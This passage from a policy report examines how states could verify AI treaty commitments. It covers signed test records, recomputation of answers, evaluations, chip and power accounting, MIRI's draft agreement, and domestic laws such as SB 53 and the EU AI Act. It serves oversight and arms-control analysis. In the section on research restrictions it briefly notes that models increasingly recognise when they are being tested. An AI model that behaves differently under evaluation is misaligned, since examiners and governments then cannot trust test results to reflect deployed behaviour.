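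State A and State B should go further and choose a judge whose weights and supporting software they can both store. That rules out a judge available only through a company's online service. When they want a better judge, they can have the old and new ones mark the same answers and adjust the pass mark before switching. They should also keep every tested version of M under State A's control, with its hash on record, so that they can repeat a disputed test.

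### A record for M

Under these rules, the record for version 7 of M might look like this, again with invented and shortened hashes:

```
model:        M, version 7, manifest hash 41d8...
test code:    hash a90b...
questions:    500 on biological weapons, salted hash 6e2f...
judge:        hash d317..., copies held by both states
attempts:     10 per question, with web search
result:       no useful help on any question
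runs:         1 registered, 1 reported
tested:       8 January 2027       expires: 8 July 2027
lapses if:    the manifest changes without an agreed test,
              the questions leak, or the equipment proves faulty
signed:       State A, State B
```

If the questions are a random sample of a larger collection, State B can be 95% confident that M would give useful help on less than about 0.6% of that collection. The service starts on 15 January. Whenever the sealed room recomputes an answer, it uses the weights and settings in manifest 41d8, so a match connects that answer to the tested system.

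In March, State A rewrites the system prompt. It publishes a new manifest, and the examiners run a short test and add the result to the record. In May, State A wants to remove the output filter because it blocks too many harmless answers. The existing record wouldn't cover the system without the filter, so State A has to keep the filter until the examiners repeat the safeguard test.

In June, the compliance test flags three answers that help with a step the January questions didn't cover. The recomputation matches, so M produced them. State A can't blame another model, and State B can't claim that State A switched models after the test. The record lapses early, State A blocks requests of that kind, and the examiners write new questions about that step before they test M again.

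## Which treaty commitments can each method support?

A signed test record combined with recomputed answers suits a promise that State A serves only models the examiners have tested. Other promises need less evidence or different evidence. The table splits nine possible commitments into the claims they contain. In the table, D is a named model that the agreement bans, and State C is a third country to which State A has promised access to M.

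| Commitment | Identity claim | Behaviour claim | Completeness claim | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computation | Which runs produced which model | None | No unreported run anywhere | Hidden or scattered chips |
| Serve only evaluated models | Every answer comes from a tested system | The tested systems meet the standard | No other service exists | Hidden clusters |
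| Don't deploy D | No service runs D or a close descendant | None, unless the ban covers imitations | No hidden copy is running | A copy needs few chips |
| A model submitted for testing stays below a ceiling on a dangerous skill | The examiners' report quotes its hash | It can't exceed the ceiling with agreed effort | None | Better techniques may raise the score |
| Keep agreed safeguards on | The whole manifest matches | The safeguards still work | Nobody reaches M without them | Use inside the developer |
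| Use a cluster for inference only | None | None | Inference accounts for all its work | Inference that feeds training elsewhere |
| Give State C access to M | State C's answers come from M | None | None | Settings that make M perform worse |
| Do no research that makes general AI more capable | Which models work on research | Those models don't do forbidden research | No secret experiments | Small experiments |
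| Humans make military decisions | None | Weapons wait for approval | No system bypasses approval | What the human actually decided |

The next table grades each method against these commitments, assuming that the two states are rivals and the equipment works as designed. "Alone" means State B could rely on the method by itself. "Combined" means the method supports part of the commitment and another method is needed for the rest. "Leads" means the method can give State B a reason to investigate but can't settle the matter. "No" means the method isn't relevant to the commitment.

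| Commitment | Attestation | Recomputation | Tests of answers alone | Evaluations | Screening sampled traffic | Chip and power accounting | Informants, searches and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Combined | Combined | Leads | Leads | No | Combined | Combined |
| Only evaluated models | Combined | Combined | Leads | Combined | Combined | Combined | Combined |
| Not deploying D | Combined | Combined | Leads | Leads | No | Combined | Combined |
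| Ceiling for a submitted model | No | No | Leads | Alone | Leads | Leads | Leads |
| Safeguards on | Combined | Combined | Leads | Combined | Combined | Leads | Leads |
| Inference only | Combined | Combined | No | No | No | Combined | Leads |
| Access to M | Combined | Alone | Leads | Leads | No | No | Leads |
| Research limits | Combined | Combined | No | Leads | Combined | Combined | Combined |
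| Human military decisions | No | No | No | Leads | No | No | Leads |

### When identity is enough

State C can check its access to M with an identity check alone. It wrote the questions and received the answers, so it has a complete record of its traffic and doesn't need network taps. It can pick some of the answers at random and have them recomputed in a sealed room. Baker and colleagues call a commitment to provide access a positive rule, because it requires State A to do something rather than refrain from something. Positive rules need only subgoal 1A, which covers whether declared outputs came about as claimed, so a hidden cluster elsewhere in State A doesn't affect the check.

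The manifest should specify how much reasoning M does before it answers, because the resellers who seem to have cut back Gemini's reasoning passed an identity check but gave much worse answers than Google did.

Harack and colleagues rate agreements to transfer AI resources, including access to AI systems, as verifiable today. Their reservation is political, because the state providing the resource has to find the risk of misuse tolerable.

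### When behaviour is enough

Suppose State A wants to publish M's weights, and the agreement allows this only if examiners cannot raise M's score on a set of biology problems above 30%. After publication, anyone can run M anywhere, so it no longer matters which model State A's chips are running. The examiners test the weights file before publication and report its hash, so anyone can later confirm that State A published the same file.

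A ceiling on every model in State A would be much harder to verify, because State B would also have to know that no untested model existed. Even a ceiling on one model needs careful wording. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. But Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do, so the test requirement would have to specify how much effort the examiners make.

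### When neither is enough

State A needs good evidence for all three kinds of claim to show that it serves only evaluated models. Most of the other commitments require such evidence for at least two.

**Safeguards.** Attestation or recomputation can show that the declared filters and prompts are in place, and screening a sample of real answers can show whether they still work. State A's researchers may have good reasons, such as testing, to use M without its filters. The agreement has to specify whether the safeguards apply to these researchers, since a promise about "the service" could exclude everyone inside the company.

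**A ban on D.** State B can confirm that the declared services run other models, and with a lineage test, the ban can also cover D's close descendants. Showing that nobody runs D elsewhere is much harder, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Pour Demain's trial ran GLM-5.1 on only eight chips, half the number that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. A ban on D is therefore verifiable only for large deployments. The ban should also define "deploy", because a developer could use D for its own research without selling access.

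**A cap on training computation.** The computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them at 40% of that speed do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. State B can estimate each of these quantities without knowing anything about the model's abilities. But it needs some evidence of the model's identity, because two reported runs that are each below the cap could be successive stages in training one model. A lineage test on the saved checkpoints would reveal the connection.

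**Inference only.** To check that a cluster isn't training a model, State B doesn't need to know which model the cluster is running. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those tests involved cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work. Scher and colleagues suggest physically limiting the speed of the links between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links than inference does, so a cluster with slow cables could run models but not train large ones.

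A more basic problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is that the distinction between training and inference is too coarse for most rules. Developers may increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and generating that text is inference. State A could use a cluster only for inference, as promised, and still produce most of the data for a training run elsewhere. To prevent this, negotiators also have to restrict what State A does with the cluster's outputs.

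**Human control of military decisions.** The methods offer the least support for this commitment. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. An evaluation could show that a weapon waits for approval during a test, but State A could load different software in a war. A log of approvals would show that someone pressed a button, but not whether that person considered the decision or approved whatever the machine proposed.

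*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests limiting computation, which inspectors could at least measure. The paper hypothesises that computation is more closely tied to certain risks in military AI than in AI generally, and calls for research to confirm this. Baker and colleagues write that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose, which is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Even if it is right, a cap on computation can't show whether a human makes the decision. A promise of human control may still be worth making, but for now each state would have to rely on the other's word and its own intelligence services.

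### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows what these commitments would look like in a treaty. It is meant to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can develop it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council.

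Most of the draft's limits concern training:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations. For runs that need approval, the developer must show the coalition's technical body all the code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list.

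States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, so that compliance with the limits could be verified. Inspectors there could use cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. These methods would verify the training cap fairly well at declared sites, and the limit on cluster size would restrict how much computing anyone could do elsewhere. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their full speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

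By the same arithmetic, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, the permitted size, could reach the limit of 10²³ operations for retraining existing models in about 73 days. The draft mentions lowering the permitted size to eight H100-equivalents, but this would only double the time. Enforcing the retraining limit would have to rely more on informants and the ban on research than on the chip count.

Another weakness of the inspection article is that, as written, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A country that suspects another of hiding a site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council acts by consensus, and those two countries are its first members. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's information and protecting their right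 to use satellites and other intelligence. An automatic trigger for inspections would be a better remedy.

Evaluations have a much smaller role. The technical body may test models that developers train within the limits, mainly to learn whether the limits need to change. It can also pause a training run if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not set a score that counts as worrisome, so the two countries could disagree about whether a pause was justified.

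Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that existing models aren't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this was manageable, because existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very far. But Scher now expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A cluster could then be used to break the ban on research even if it ran only approved old models. Inspectors would have to screen what the models were working on, so the draft would come to depend on evidence about behaviour.

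### The rules that Baker and Cankaya consider

Baker and colleagues list nine hypothetical rules, at least six of which involve evaluations. One rule would require regular tests of frontier models for risks to international security, and another would halt development or large-scale deployment while a model posed unmanageable risks. Others would require safeguards in proportion to the measured risk, or publication of test results.

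They argue that much of the verification work is the same for all nine rules. Inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run the test for that rule. This is convincing for the equipment, since one sealed room could be used to check many rules. But the rules differ greatly in how clear the test results can be. Counting the operations in a training run is fairly straightforward. But another of the nine is that widely used models should promote norms such as truthfulness, and two governments could examine the same answers and disagree about whether they were truthful.

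Simpler rules need fewer methods. For a cap on the number of chips a state owns, Baker and colleagues would require only a declaration and a search for undeclared clusters. State B could verify the cap without learning how State A used the chips, but it would not find out how dangerous the resulting models were.

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for subgoals 1A and 2A, so it suits most of the commitments about a declared cluster. Verifying a training cap or a ban on D also requires searching for undeclared clusters, which the gateway can't do.

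### Restrictions on research

Limits on training computation weaken if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations by using about 3.7 × 10²². The draft agreement therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the computation needed to train it.

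Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban, in four groups, each with the most promising first. The mechanisms closest to identity and behaviour checks rank low. Restricting chips to approved models is last of the five mechanisms for monitoring declared chips, and testing models for unexplained gains in capability is eleventh of the twelve for monitoring declared organisations.

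Capability tests deserve their low ranking because nobody can closely predict a model's capability from the data and computation that went into it, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If all research has stopped, a model that is much better than expected suggests that somebody has broken the ban, but Scher concludes that a surprising score is only a reason for inspectors to investigate further.

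The mechanisms that Scher considers especially useful include whistleblowers for secret projects, automated code review for known organisations, and checking every large training run for new methods. A secret team might invent a better training method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters and compare the training code with methods that existed before the ban, the team can't use its discovery on them.

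The commitment is weakest against small experiments. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But people in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team with a few chips would struggle to tell which of its ideas would work at scale.

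Automation could make a ban much harder to verify. Whistleblowing works because research needs people, and any of them might report a violation. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs chips but hardly any staff. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason.

### Why most drafts count chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, seven include on-site inspectors, and only three include rerunning declared work. The comparison covers only measures for controlling hardware, so it doesn't show whether the proposals also include model evaluations.

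There are good practical reasons to start with hardware. Ansari describes computation as detectable, because large training runs need buildings and power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable. Baker and colleagues compared the things that go into an AI model by how specialised they are and how much space they take up:

| Resource | Mainly used for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
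|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively specialised | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively specialised | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |

Of the things a treaty could limit, chips are the only one that inspectors can both find without searching every office and count without looking into much unrelated activity.

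Another reason to limit computation is that a government can apply the limit before anyone trains the model, whereas examiners can test a model only once it exists in some form. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but they use computation as a substitute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

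Critics reply that a compute threshold can be easy to check and still be set at the wrong level. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

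More efficient algorithms cause the opposite error by letting a dangerous model stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would make this worse. A developer may also make a model more capable by distilling a larger one into it, fine-tuning it or letting it reason for longer when it answers. None of these necessarily shows up as one large training run.

Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all trusted developers to report their own computation for these thresholds, and none has set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

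These objections are strong against using computation as the only measure of danger, but weaker against using it to decide which models examiners should test. A low threshold would then lead to some unnecessary tests, and the test results would determine what a developer may do. Negotiators could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, although a low enough threshold would cover more developers than inspectors could visit.

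### What domestic laws require

Domestic laws already require some of the documents that an international agreement would use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. None of the 19 countries legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the results.

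That study didn't cover the United States, where several states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false statements about those risks. It sets no standard test or passing score, and doesn't require developers to prove that the model they assessed is the one customers use.

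From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These reports could reveal that a deployed model behaves worse than its assessment suggested, but only after an incident has occurred. Neither requirement proves that the model in service is the one that was assessed.

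Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to a July 2026 explanation by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the one in service. But a match would only show that the models were the same at the time of the audit, and the developer might release several new versions before the next one.

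The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct duty to evaluate. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to make the model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the system around it. If so, a company could follow the code without making clear whether its test results cover a new system prompt or filter. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, so it could check a suspicious service. But neither the Act nor the code requires developers to prove routinely that the deployed model is the one they tested.

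Within its own country, a government can partly make up for this gap by demanding a company's records, questioning its staff under oath and fining it for lying. State B can do none of these things in State A. Lawmakers could still make a future agreement easier to verify by requiring each safety report to include a hash of the tested system's manifest, and each service to state which manifest it is running. A dishonest developer could state the wrong manifest, but regulators, auditors and eventually foreign inspectors would have a specific claim to check.
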